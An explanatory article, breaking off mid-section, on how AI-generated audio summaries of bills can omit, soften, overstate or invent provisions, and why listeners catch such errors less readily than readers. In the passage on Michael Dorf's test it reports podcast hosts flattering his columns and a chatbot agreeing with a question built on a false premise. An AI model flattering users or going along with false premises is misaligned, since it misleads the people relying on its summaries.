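# Checking AI-generated audio summaries of legislation for errors and omissions

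## How a bill becomes a spoken summary, and who listens

An AI-generated audio summary of legislation is a recording, typically ten to twenty minutes long, in which synthetic voices explain a bill or policy report. Many are in the style of a podcast, with two "hosts" discussing the document. A language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) writes the script, and a speech system reads it aloud. The best-known tool for making these summaries is Google's Gemini Notebook, which was called NotebookLM until July 2026.

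Legislators and their staff have more to read than they have time for, so AI-generated audio summaries of bills, or *spoken summaries*, appeal to them. But someone who listens to a spoken summary instead of reading the bill can't easily notice when it leaves out a rule or gets one wrong. Judging a summary takes some knowledge of what bills contain and how the software turns them into speech.

### What a bill contains

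A bill is a set of proposed changes to the law. Its working unit is the *provision*: one rule about who must, may or may not do what, under which conditions and from when. An invented housing bill has the usual parts:

- A definition: a "large landlord" is anyone who owns 20 or more rental units.
- A duty: a large landlord shall let the city inspect every unit once every two years.
- An exception: the duty does not apply to units less than five years old.
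- A permission: the city may charge the landlord up to $50 per inspection.
- A penalty: a landlord who refuses an inspection owes $500 per unit per month.
- A date: the act takes effect on January 1, 2028.
- Amending language: in section 12(b) of the Housing Code, strike "ten days" and insert "thirty days".

Changing a single word or number can change what the bill requires. If "may" becomes "shall", every city has to charge the fee. If the 20 in the definition becomes a 2, the inspection duty applies to far more landlords, even though the sentence stating that duty is unchanged.

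The amending line is the hardest to summarize because a reader has to check the Housing Code to learn that section 12(b), in this example, sets the time a tenant has to answer an eviction notice. The bill triples that time without using the word "tenant" or "eviction". Much real legislation in the United States consists of lines like this one.

### From document to recording

Making a spoken summary takes a few clicks. According to Google's help page, *Generate Audio Overview in Gemini Notebook*, the user uploads a document and selects "Audio Overview". The user can also choose a format, language and length, and write an instruction, such as a topic to focus on.

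Users don't see the remaining steps. *NotebookLM's automatically generated podcasts are surprisingly effective* (Willison, 2024) quotes a description of them that Steven Johnson, NotebookLM's editorial director, gave on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*. The software generates an outline and revises it, then writes a detailed script, critiques it and revises that too. Next it adds "disfluencies", meaning the banter, pauses and "likes" of ordinary talk, and a speech system voices the result. Willison thought this system was probably SoundStorm, a Google research system that produces a conversation from a transcript with the speakers marked and a short sample of each voice. Google may have changed the process since 2024, but any tool of this type needs a script and a voice.

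Meaning can change at almost every step:

- **Upload.** If the user uploads the housing bill without the Housing Code, the model can skip the line about section 12(b), repeat it unexplained, or fill in its subject from what it learned in training. The filled-in version may even be right, but nothing in the uploaded text supports it.
- **Outline.** Here the software picks what to talk about. A provision that misses the outline will probably miss the recording too.
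- **Script.** The model rewrites legal language as conversation. An exception can vanish because the sentence runs better without it, and "may" can turn into "will".
- **Critique.** This pass could repair earlier damage. In the passage Willison quotes, though, Johnson does not mention comparing the script with the source, so it may only improve the flow.
- **Banter.** A "kind of" in front of a duty, or an enthusiastic "exactly!" after a guess, can shade how binding or how certain a rule sounds.

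Generating the speech is the safest step. Google warns on its help page of glitches such as random speaker switches and a third voice, which a listener will usually notice. An unclear number, such as "fifteen" heard for "fifty", is more dangerous because it is easier to miss.

In one reported case, information seems to have been lost at the outline or script step. According to EnterpriseAM, a business newsletter, The Washington Post gave NotebookLM the privacy policy of Meta, Facebook's owner, and the resulting podcast left out how the company uses people's data. That is arguably the main thing a reader wants from a privacy policy.

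The script is also written for an imagined audience. Willison describes how one user, Jaden Geller, got the hosts to discuss their own instructions, which apparently describe an ideal listener who values efficiency and require neutrality on controversial subjects. The hosts were improvising, so this is weak evidence of what the prompt contains. Still, a script for a curious, hurried member of the public would plausibly leave out different provisions than a script for a legislator about to vote.

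Ordinary text-to-speech involves none of this because it performs only the last step, reading a document aloud word for word. Publishers' warnings reflect this difference. The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper, offers machine-read versions of its articles, and the notice above *Iowa Legislature used AI program for 2025 session* (Marchel Hoff, 2025) covers only possible mispronunciations. Google's notice for Audio Overviews covers "inaccuracies" as well as glitches.

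### Faithfulness and coverage

Two measures describe how well a spoken summary represents a bill. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which the source document supports the summary's content. *Coverage* is the share of the source's important provisions that the summary conveys correctly. If a checker splits the summary into single checkable claims, or *statements*, both become simple fractions:

faithfulness = supported statements ÷ all statements

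coverage = important provisions conveyed correctly ÷ all important provisions

Suppose the housing bill has four important provisions: the inspection duty (with its definition and exception), the fee, the penalty, and the longer time to answer an eviction notice. A summary that accurately describes only the duty and the fee has 100% faithfulness and 50% coverage. A summary that describes all four accurately in four statements, but adds a fifth that is not in the bill, that tenants may withhold rent until the inspection, has 100% coverage and 80% faithfulness. Either summary could badly mislead a legislator, and a check for one fault will not find the other.

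Faithfulness is also different from truth. If the bill's preamble gives a wrong figure for unsafe apartments, a summary that repeats the figure is faithful. Adding a correct fact about housing law that is not in the bill makes a summary less faithful, because listeners want to know what the bill contains and the addition can mislead them about that.

Google's own descriptions touch on both measures. In the launch announcement, *NotebookLM now lets you listen to a conversation about your sources*, Wang (2024) cautioned that the discussions were "not a comprehensive or objective view of a topic" and that the hosts sometimes introduced inaccuracies. The current help page describes the overviews as summaries of the "key topics" in a source, designed to reflect it objectively. Google does not promise in either text that a summary will include every important provision.

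### From Audio Overviews to live conversation

Google launched Audio Overviews on September 11, 2024. At first the hosts spoke only English and listeners could not interrupt them. In December, Google's *NotebookLM gets a new look, audio interactivity and a premium version* announced a way to "join" the conversation and question the hosts by voice. By then users had generated more than 350 years' worth of audio.

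In September 2025 Google added three audio formats to NotebookLM alongside the default "Deep Dive", according to TechRadar's *Google NotebookLM's AI podcast hosts can now get into an argument*. In "The Brief" a single speaker gives the main points in under two minutes. "The Critique" offers feedback on the document, and in "The Debate" the hosts take opposing sides. A debate about a bill could be useful to a legislator, but it gives the model more opportunity to add arguments that aren't in the bill.

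NotebookLM became Gemini Notebook on July 16, 2026. Woodward (2026) reported in *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook* that more than 30 million people and over 600,000 organizations use it. Its Audio Overviews kept their name and now come in more than 80 languages, but listeners can still join the hosts mid-conversation only in English.

Live voice chat is the newest addition. Google announced it on September 15, 2026, as part of a set of study tools (Wuellner, 2026, *Sharpen your study routine with new Gemini Notebook tools*). Users can talk with the mobile app in nearly 100 languages and interrupt it at any time, and Google promises that each answer will be based on the uploaded sources. Europa Press' *Gemini Notebook estrena conversaciones con la IA en tiempo real* (2026) reported that subscribers to the top-priced plan would get it that week and others later, while TestingCatalog's *Gemini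 Notebook adds Voice Chats and Interactive Reports* (2026) listed it only as "coming soon". These dates should be treated with some caution, because Europa Press also expected the app's new audio recorder that week, but Li (2026), in *Gemini Notebook for Android, iOS adds built-in audio recorder*, reported its arrival on October 27.

An Audio Overview is a fixed recording, so an aide can check it by replaying it, transcribing it and comparing it with the bill. In a live chat, the model composes each answer on the spot, and the provisions that come up depend on what the user thinks to ask.

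### Who listens

Tommy Tuberville, a US senator from Alabama, is the clearest example of a legislator who listens to AI. On long drives across the state, he asks ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programs, and it answers aloud, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a Washington Post story from August 2026. Tuberville compared it to talking to an expert, and added, "You don't know whether or not they're 100 percent correct." Both chambers of Congress allow chatbots for official work.

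This is similar to a spoken summary, but not quite one. The story doesn't mention Tuberville uploading a bill. Without a source document, a checker could assess whether an answer was true, but not whether it was faithful to the source.

Daniel Schuman, who writes a newsletter about Congress, tried something closer. In First Branch Forecast's *AI for EZ learning & building a post-Chevron Congress* (2024), he fed NotebookLM the newsletter itself, a report from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which does research for legislators, and another from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The table adds rough word counts, assuming 150 spoken words a minute and 450 words on a printed page.

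| Document | Approximate length | Audio | Words spoken | Share of original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CRS report on exceptions to the First Amendment | 35 pages, 15,800 words | 20 min | 3,000 | 19% |
| GAO report on preventing a dirty bomb | 50 pages, 22,500 words | 16 min | 2,400 | 11% |
| The newsletter | 3,000 words | 13 min | 1,950 | 65% |

These shares overstate the coverage, since some of the spoken words are banter. Reading the CRS report aloud in full would take about an hour and three quarters. The length of the audio has little relation to the length of the document. The longest of the three documents got less time than the CRS report, and only three minutes more than a newsletter. If the same is true of bills, summaries of the longest ones will omit the most. Schuman thought the tool worked "pretty darn well" and noted that the usual problems with AI accuracy remained,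 but did not describe checking the audio against the reports.

Other people make spoken summaries for the public. Pelkey, in *AI on Capitol Hill*, used NotebookLM to turn official documents from Congress into episodes of 11 to 23 minutes, the latest listed from March 2025. The podcast advertises "Bill Breakdown" episodes, but the listed ones cover the daily record of proceedings. One 11-minute episode covers a day when the Senate met for 38 seconds and the House did not meet. Its written notes call the presiding senator, James C. Justice of West Virginia, "Jane C. Justice", and the notes to another episode call the Laken Riley Act the "Lake and Riley Act". The second error looks like a mishearing made in transcribing the audio, so the recording itself may have the name right.

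Illinois Capitol Group, a lobbying firm, used the same tool to make *State by State AI Regulations Taking Shape*, which runs just under 12 minutes and covers state legislation on surveillance pricing, ticketing bots, AI transparency and consumer protection. That leaves perhaps 440 words for each subject. A firm with clients has an interest in how such bills are presented, and a listener can't tell from the audio what instructions, if any, the firm gave the software.

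Johnson named "arcane City Council meetings" as an intended use, according to the audio-software company Descript. Muni Matters, a podcast that uses AI hosts to cover such meetings, carries a disclaimer that its makers have no control over the hosts' tone or "perceived biases", and refers listeners to official sources for anything critical.

There is less evidence of AI audio summaries being used outside the United States. Slides from October 2024 on the Norwegian government's website, Regjeringen.no, link to an "AI podcast" that NotebookLM made from a document, with no indication of its intended audience. In Denmark, the municipalities' association, KL, describes five early AI projects for local politicians in *Kunstig intelligens i arbejdet som kommunalpolitiker*, none of which produces podcasts. The closest is in Kalundborg, which is building a search tool for council meetings that can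 translate files and read them aloud, and that always displays the original source next to its answer. Peter Kyle, as Britain's technology secretary, called ChatGPT a "very good tutor", but The Independent does not mention him listening to audio.

None of this reporting includes a count of officials who listen to AI summaries of bills, so it is unknown how common the habit is. A few named people do something close to it.

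### The case for listening

Audio makes documents accessible to people who are blind or dyslexic, or who follow speech more easily than legal prose, and the choice of 80 languages helps those who read the language of the bill poorly. People can also listen when they can't read, such as during a commute, a hands-free use that AARP, the American organization for older people, describes to its members. Schuman's newsletter episode took five to ten minutes to generate. Google, which sells the product, adds that some people learn and remember better from conversations, which may be true. Plain text-to-speech provides some of these benefits without rewriting anything, but the listener needs an hour or two.

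The best argument for audio summaries is that legislators would often otherwise read very little, or nothing. Joe Nguyen, a state senator in Washington, had to discuss hundreds of budget items worth billions of dollars from a one-line description of each, and turned to ChatGPT for background, according to GeekWire's *How this state senator uses AI to augment his staff*. Amber Hulse, a state senator in South Dakota, where legislators have no full-time staff, uses AI for almost everything, including policy research. Hartwich (2025), in *Empowering local government through AI*, makes a similar case for councillors in New Zealand, who are often overwhelmed by technical reports outside their expertise. None of these cases involves audio, but the shortage of time and help is the same. A 3,000-word conversation with a few mistakes in it could well leave a legislator better informed than a one-line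 description would, but it could easily leave them worse informed than a careful memo from staff who have read the bill.

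## The ways a spoken summary can misstate a bill

Some kinds of mistake in a spoken summary misinform a legislator more than others. An *omission* is an important provision that the summary does not convey. A *change of force* is a provision that the summary reports as weaker than it is in the bill (softened), or as stronger or broader (overstated). An *invention* is a statement about the bill that nothing in the bill supports.

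*LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that do legal work, uses finer categories. It separates misstated thresholds, wrong penalties and missing exceptions, and counts a missing exception only if it would change the outcome. A similar test for omissions makes sense for summaries, because a twelve-minute recording has to leave things out, and much of what it leaves out won't change anyone's vote.

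### A worked example

The bill and script below are invented. The bill requires health clinics to report data breaches and has 12 provisions. The script contains eight statements about the bill.

| No. | Provision in the bill | Statement in the script | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Clinics shall report data breaches within 72 hours | Clinics are "encouraged" to report within 72 hours | Softened |
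| 2 | Clinics with under 10 staff are exempt | The bill covers every clinic | Overstated |
| 3 | Fines for not reporting run up to $5,000 a day | Fines reach $5,000 a day | Right |
| 4 | The agency may audit clinics | The agency can audit | Right |
| 5 | Patients may not bring private lawsuits | None | Omitted |
| 6 | The bill overrides local rules | None | Omitted |
| 7 | "30 days" becomes "90 days" in an existing record-keeping law | Clinics keep records for 90 days, not 30 | Right |
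| 8 | The bill authorizes $12 million but does not appropriate it | The bill spends $12 million | Overstated |
| 9 | "Breach" excludes encrypted data | None | Omitted |
| 10 | The agency makes a yearly report | None | Omitted |
| 11 | The act takes effect on January 1, 2028 | It starts in January 2028 | Right |
| 12 | The act expires after five years | None | Omitted |
| – | Nothing | A fund compensates patients | Invented |

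Four of the summary's eight statements are correct, and it omits five of the bill's provisions. The most serious error is the word "encouraged", which turns the bill's central duty into advice. A subtler error is the statement that the bill "spends" $12 million, when the bill only authorizes that amount. An authorization allows a program to receive money, but a separate appropriation has to provide it. A legislator who hears "spends" will think the program has funding, when it may never receive any.

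The exemption for small clinics shows how close an omission can be to a change of force. If the script had not mentioned small clinics, its error on provision 2 would be an omission. The words "every clinic" make it a false statement, which a checker can find by comparing each claim in the script with the bill.

Errors can also combine. The script describes a compensation fund that isn't in the bill and omits the ban on lawsuits, so a listener would believe that the bill gives patients money when it actually takes away their right to sue.

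### Compression and lost qualifiers

Many omissions occur because the script is much shorter than the bill. For *FABLES* (2024), annotators checked AI summaries of whole books and found that every model left out key information. The models also tended to give too much weight to back matter, such as the author's biography. Newer models are probably better at choosing what to include.

Shortening a bill can also make a summary overstate it, because qualifiers are the easiest words to cut. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026), a study of Greek legislation, uses phrases like "subject to" and "except where" as a measure of a law's complexity, since each one adds a branch that the reader has to track. If a summary drops such a phrase, the rule seems to apply to more people than it does.

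The best evidence that language models drop qualifiers comes from science rather than law. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original texts. One of the originals concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide beat a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. This summary left out the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added "safe", which does not appear in the original conclusion.

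Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three changes: from a specific group to a whole category, from past tense to present, and from a description to a recommendation. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of one of these types. The table shows how many summaries of those abstracts contained one, first with a plain request for a summary and then with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

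| Model | Plain request | With accuracy instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse. The errors were also biased toward broader conclusions. With the plain request, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 conclusions and narrowed only 3. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to a significant difference, with 40 broad conclusions. Shortening a text does not inevitably cause this bias. On full-length medical articles, summaries by human experts were about as cautious as the articles, while the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the AI summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training may be responsible, because the people who rate a model's answers may prefer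 confident, widely applicable ones, but they did not test this.

A summary of a bill can also widen a specific group to a whole category, for example by turning "clinics with ten or more staff" into "clinics". The change of tense mostly doesn't carry over, since bills aren't reports of past experiments. The models are old by now, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but researchers still consider the fault worth testing for. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) uses finance texts full of narrow claims, such as a 12% rise among retail clients in the Asia-Pacific region, which a summary might report as a rise everywhere.

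Listeners may also take a rule to apply more widely than the summary states. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested how 432 people and two chatbots, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek, interpreted scientific conclusions. Laypeople took unqualified statements like "statins reduce cardiovascular events" to apply more widely than most scientists did, and the chatbots' interpretations were broader still. If people interpret laws the same way, they will take "clinics must report breaches" to mean all clinics, even though the sentence doesn't say so.

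The evidence on softened obligations is much thinner. *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) counted words of obligation in text by people and by AI. The AI text used "should" and "have to" less often than the human text, but used "must" and "need to" at least as often. This doesn't look like a general tendency to weaken duties, although the study covered texts such as stories, essays and answers to questions, not summaries. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) reports an error in the opposite direction, in which a model translating a legal text into formal logic turned permission to close a consumer's complaint into an obligation to close it. The error did not recur with later prompts. A "shall" could still become "encouraged" in a chatty script, but how often this happens is unknown.

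### What the model already knows

Even when the uploaded document is complete, a model can add things it learned in training. *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents* (Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy, 2026) describes a NotebookLM podcast about "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models. The podcast mentioned ChatGPT as part of the paper's legacy. This is true, but nothing in the paper supports it, because ChatGPT did not exist in 2017.

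Dutta and colleagues also had several models write podcast scripts from 1,500 documents. A model judge (a language model that grades another model's output) scored each speaker's turn from 1 to 5 for how well the document supported it. Scripts based on academic papers did worst, averaging 3.38, and those based on policy documents did best, at 4.05. Dutta and colleagues think the difference reflects what the models already knew about each field. The 4.05 is not good evidence that scripts based on bills would do as well, because the policy documents were government reports, which explain their subject in ordinary prose. Bills explain very little, which leaves more gaps for models to fill with background knowledge.

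The invented compensation fund could easily arise this way. Settlements after real data breaches often include such a fund, so a model's training data contains many examples.

A model's background knowledge can override the document it is given. *BLT* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) took passages from the US Code, the compilation of federal statutes, and made one small change to each, such as adding one to a number or swapping "shall" and "may". It then gave models the altered text and asked for the exact wording of the changed passage. In 1,000 trials, GPT-4-turbo returned the original wording 44 times, and three other models did so between 4 and 17 times. These rates are low and the models are old, but the task was only to copy text from the prompt. The mistake is a problem for summaries of bills, because bills are meant to change the law. Karen Donfried, who directs the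 Congressional Research Service, named "outdated information" among the risks of AI, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026).

A spoken summary can present outdated law as current. Law professor Michael Dorf describes an example from 2024 in *NotebookLM's Podcast Feature Is Not Ready for Prime Time*, a post on his blog, Dorf on Law. He gave NotebookLM his eight latest columns for the legal commentary site Verdict and got back a nine-minute conversation. The hosts got some of the law right, including the Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law override state law. But they twice discussed how a future president could restrict abortion "without overruling Roe v. Wade". In 2022, the Supreme Court had already overruled Roe, the 1973 decision that protected abortion rights, and nothing Dorf wrote suggested otherwise. The hosts probably made this error because the model learned from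 decades of writing in which Roe was still the law.

Dorf then typed a question containing the same mistake, asking whether he worried that a Trump administration might restrict abortion "even without overturning Roe v. Wade". The chatbot answered yes and gave what Dorf considered an excellent summary of one of his columns. A current model would probably not get Roe wrong, but it could be out of date on an obscure state statute that changed last year. A legislator using live voice chat could also introduce an error by asking a question with a false premise.

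### The need for a story

A conversation needs a connecting theme, which a list of provisions lacks, so a conversational summary may impose one. The hosts of Dorf's podcast claimed that all eight columns showed how what the law calls something can have important practical consequences. This was a fair description of one column. Another column was about whether a rifle counts as a machine gun when fitted with a bump stock, a device that lets a semiautomatic rifle fire rapidly. The hosts made it part of the naming theme, but Dorf had sided with the judges who cared about how the weapon functions, which is close to the opposite point.

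Dorf's test made this problem more likely because the columns were unrelated. A summary of a bill on a single subject is less likely to invent a false theme, but budget bills and omnibus bills also combine many unrelated subjects.

Telling a story can also lead the script away from the document. In an example from Dutta and colleagues, a conversation about a handout for an environmental science course drifted into why human impacts on the environment matter in general. A script about the clinic bill could likewise spend two minutes on how frightening data breaches are and never mention the expiry date. Yearly reports, expiry dates and overrides of local rules are especially easy to leave out because they don't suit a conversation.

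Dorf also found the hosts too flattering about his columns, and joked that Google should add a "sycophancy dial" and turn it down from 11 to 5. A script that praised a bill as much would probably overemphasize the provisions that make the bill look good.

Invented details are hardest to dismiss when they fit the story. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a benchmark based on Korean court judgments, includes a case in which the Supreme Court held a mortgage contract void because one party lacked the capacity to make decisions. The Court rejected the lower court's reasoning and sent the case back. One model accepted a summary in which the Court agreed with the lower court and applied something like a fixed IQ threshold. Both details are plausible in a dispute about capacity, but they reverse the ruling and distort its reasons.

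### Bills that amend other laws

An amendment, like the housing bill's line about section 12(b), makes sense only alongside the law it changes. According to *Towards an Automatic Consolidation of French Law* (2023), France's official journal publishes the original law and then each set of amendments, but never the full amended text, which staff at the government's legal website have to put together by hand.

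Some legislatures, such as Minnesota's, reprint existing law inside the bill, with deletions struck through and additions underlined. Most of the text in such a bill may already be law, and the marks that show the changes can disappear when software converts the file to plain text. Plural Policy (2023), a company that makes legislation-tracking software, found that its model often failed to distinguish current law from proposed law.

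One of its tests used a Minnesota bill to remove the cap on how much Social Security income taxpayers can subtract from their taxable income. The summary left out the removal of the cap. In *summarizing bills with genai*, another account of the same tests, a policy expert calls the removal "a huge part of the impact of the bill". The summary also listed several definitions as part of the proposal, though the bill didn't change them.

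Giving the model only the changes doesn't solve this. As Plural Policy pointed out, raising a minimum wage from $12 to $15 can mean changing a single character, and that character alone doesn't show that the change concerns wages. The company eventually found a combination of models and prompts that identified most changes correctly. Today's models are far more capable than those of 2023, and one that receives both the bill and the current law should do much better. But someone has to supply the current law, or the software has to look it up. That law may refer to other laws, as the study of Greek legislation notes.

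In the clinic example, the script correctly states that clinics will keep records for 90 days instead of 30, but a checker can confirm this only by reading the record-keeping law. If the 30 days in that law were the deadline for giving patients copies of their records, the same sentence would be wrong, and a model could still have produced it by guessing.

### True statements that mislead

A summary can mislead by omission even when everything it says is accurate. Suppose the script about the clinic bill made only four claims: clinics must report breaches within 72 hours, fines run up to $5,000 a day, the agency may audit, and the act takes effect in January 2028. The bill supports all four, and a legislator who heard them would think it was a tough law. But the script would have left out six provisions, almost all of which make the law weaker: the bill exempts small clinics, does not cover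 breaches of encrypted data, bars patients from suing, overrides local rules that may be stricter, guarantees no money, and expires after five years.

*Beware of deception* (2023) defines a half-truth as a partly true statement that intentionally omits details that would significantly change its meaning. An AI summary can have the same effect unintentionally. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) examines a similar problem in news previews, which pair a headline with a picture. Misleading previews usually stayed on the article's topic but distorted its implications, most often because background was missing. Adding the missing background or condition often fixed them. For the clinic bill, the missing condition is "unless they have fewer than ten staff", which would take about two seconds to say.

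Law is especially easy to misstate because a rule and its exception can be in different places. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, describe someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. An answer could accurately cite the rule that gives 30 days for civil appeals but omit the next part, which gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The person could then give up on an appeal they still had a month to file.

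A summary can also mislead when it copies the source word for word. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) looks at summaries made entirely of sentences from the original. One put a sentence about the deaths of more than 200 climbers right after one about cleaning up trash on a mountain, so the climbers seemed to have died collecting trash, when they had died trying to reach the peak. Podcast hosts often join sentences with "so" and "which means". "The agency can audit clinics, so they could be looking at $5,000 a day" joins two true statements about the clinic bill, but it implies that the fine is for failing an audit, when the bill imposes it for not reporting a breach.

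## Why errors are hard to catch by ear

Suppose a legislator plays the script about the clinic bill in the car. A host explains that clinics are "encouraged" to report data breaches within 72 hours. In the bill, reporting is a duty. To catch the error, the legislator has to:

1. hear the statement, including the one word that is wrong;
2. hold its wording in memory, because the sound disappears as soon as the host finishes;
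3. recall the matching provision or find it in the bill, although the host gives no section number and the bill is probably not in the car;
4. compare the two closely enough to notice that "encouraged" has replaced "shall"; and
5. follow the next statement, which begins before steps 2 to 4 are over.

Someone checking a written summary has to do most of this too, but can stop at "encouraged", search the bill for "72", and reread a sentence after losing track. A listener has much less time. At 150 words a minute, a 12-minute recording contains about 120 sentences of 15 words, or one every six seconds. Spending 30 seconds checking each one would take an hour.

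A listener has to suspect an error before pausing the recording to check it, and pausing is awkward while driving or walking. Finding the passage again is also slow, because nobody can skim audio. Other people are unlikely to notice that the listener has lost track. *Towards Detecting and Mitigating Cognitive Bias in Spoken Conversational Search* (2024) points out that audio offers few observable signs of comprehension or focus, whereas researchers studying on-screen search can at least record clicks.

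Experiments on listening test whether listeners understand less than readers, whether they trust the content more, and whether they catch fewer errors. These questions are easy to confuse, but a person can fully understand a false statement without noticing the error. No experiment seems to have tested legislators or their staff on any of the three. The participants were mostly paid online volunteers and students, so the results apply to officials only by analogy.

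### Understanding

On average, people understand about as much by listening as by reading. Clinton-Lisell (2021) combined 46 studies with 4,687 participants and found that readers scored 0.07 standard deviations higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. This is the best evidence against the idea that audio is inherently worse than text for taking in information, and it should reassure a legislator who only wants the gist of a bill.

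Readers had a small advantage over listeners (0.13 standard deviations) when they could set their own pace, but no reliable advantage when the experimenter set it. The two groups did equally well on questions about what a text literally stated, but readers did better, by 0.36 standard deviations, on questions that required an inference. This difference matters for someone checking a summary of a bill, because much of what a bill does has to be inferred by putting several provisions together.

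*Strategies to reduce the negative effects of spoken explanatory text* (Singh, Marcus and Ayres, 2016) reports two experiments on this kind of combining, with 125 tenth-grade boys in Sydney. The boys studied a text of about 300 words on the economic cycle. Some heard a recording of it twice, without being able to stop or rewind, and others read it for the same length of time. They then answered eight questions that each drew on one passage and four that required combining several. The table shows the average scores of the boys who had only the continuous text or recording.

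| Questions | Read | Heard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One passage, experiment 1 | 72% | 66% |
| One passage, experiment 2 | 67% | 69% |
| Several passages, experiment 1 | 56% | 36% |
| Several passages, experiment 2 | 40% | 19% |

The listeners remembered single facts about as well as the readers did, but were much worse at connecting them. Each group had only 15 to 21 boys, so the size of the gap is uncertain, and an essay question that also required combining information showed no significant difference in the first experiment. Still, the gap on questions about connecting facts appeared in both experiments, with a recording barely two minutes long. Adding five-second pauses between passages did not help.

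Listeners can catch some errors in a spoken summary only by connecting separate statements. If the hosts link the $5,000 fine to audits, for example, a listener has to remember that the fine is for failing to report breaches, which the hosts may have discussed five minutes earlier.

People learn less when information disappears before they can process it, which psychologists call the *transient information effect*. *The Relationship Between Cognitive Offloading and the Transient Information Effect* (Chen, Allen and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the limits of working memory, which can hold only a few new items at once. A listener has to keep earlier items in mind while new ones arrive, but a reader can look back. The paper gives the example of solving the equation (a + b)/c = d for a, which may be unintelligible to a beginner who only hears it. An amendment that strikes "ten days" from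 section 12(b) and inserts "thirty days" is probably similarly hard to follow by ear for someone who doesn't know the section.

The closest this research comes to legislation is a 2012 experiment that Singh and colleagues describe. Participants learned the eight steps by which a government bill passes, and those who read the explanation learned more than those who heard it. Pauses did help the listeners in that experiment, perhaps because each step was self-contained, which the provisions of a bill often aren't.

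A speaker's phrasing also affects which details listeners pass on. In *Hedging Memory*, an abstract published by the Society for Text and Discourse, Liu and Fox Tree compared spontaneous stories with later retellings. Both the storytellers and their listeners were less likely to repeat a quantity if the storyteller had originally hedged it. The word "like" had no such effect. If spoken summaries work the same way, a legislator who hears that fines are "maybe $5,000 a day" is less likely to repeat the figure to a colleague than one who hears "like, $5,000 a day".

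### Trust

People tend to find the same words slightly more credible when they hear them than when they read them. *Is Hearing Really Believing?* (Gaiser and Utz, 2024) reports two experiments in Germany with about 400 people each. Half of the participants read short answers to questions, laid out like search results, and the other half heard the same answers in the synthetic voice of a smart speaker. On a seven-point credibility scale, the heard answers averaged 5.66 and the read ones 5.44. In the repeat experiment, the averages were 5.75 and 5.54. The difference of about a fifth of a point is small but seems to be real.

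Each answer also named a reputable source, a dubious source or none. In both experiments, listeners found answers with no source as credible as those with a reputable one, so the hosts of a spoken summary may seem just as credible if they never cite a section of the bill. Utz suggests that people treat a voice assistant like a conversation partner, whom they normally assume to be telling the truth without asking for sources. Readers rated unsourced answers as less credible in the first experiment but not in the second, so it isn't clear that they are more careful about sources than listeners.

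If that is right, the conversational style should matter as well as the sound. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, with 1,222 people, that tried to separate the two. Participants received the same answers as a static encyclopedia page, as text typed out by a chatbot, or as speech from a voice assistant. In both experiments, participants found the spoken answers more credible than the static page. Yet when asked which sources were trustworthy in general, they put online encyclopedias first. A legislator could similarly share Tuberville's general doubt about whether ChatGPT is "100 percent correct" and still believe each answer it gives.

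*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* supports the idea that style itself affects credibility. People who read false health texts rated them as more credible when they appeared as a chatbot conversation than as an article, and a discussion forum format had a similar effect. A spoken summary with two hosts combines conversation with voice, which might add their effects together, but none of these experiments used two synthetic hosts talking to each other.

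How a voice sounds can also affect credibility. In *The Sound of Intellect*, evaluators, including professional recruiters, judged job candidates more competent, thoughtful and intelligent when they heard the candidates' pitches than when they read them. The effect remained when trained actors read written pitches aloud, so it didn't depend on the candidates' own delivery. These were human voices, though, and synthetic ones might not impress people as much.

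Poor sound makes a recording less believable. According to Lab Manager's *What Makes Someone Believe or Reject Science?*, Eryn Newman of the Australian National University found that the audio quality of scientists' recordings affected whether listeners believed them, whatever the topic. One of the researchers told USC Today, "Anything that makes you stumble, makes the information seem less true." A human speaker's stumble might be a sign of uncertainty, but a speech system reads an invented provision as smoothly as a real one.

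Not every study finds that people trust audio more than text. *Seeing Is Believing* presented three false stories to rural and urban users of messaging apps in India as text, audio or video. Video was the most credible, but Gaiser and Utz report that audio and text did not differ significantly. They also cite older studies of online news in which people judged text more favorably. A voice may add a little credibility in some settings and none in others.

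### Catching errors

Half of the answers in Gaiser and Utz's experiments contained false information, such as advice to feed a wolf. These errors lowered the credibility ratings readers gave by 0.57 points, but lowered those listeners gave by only 0.36. In the repeat experiment, the drops were 0.50 and 0.31. In both experiments, listeners' ratings fell only about 60% as much as readers'.

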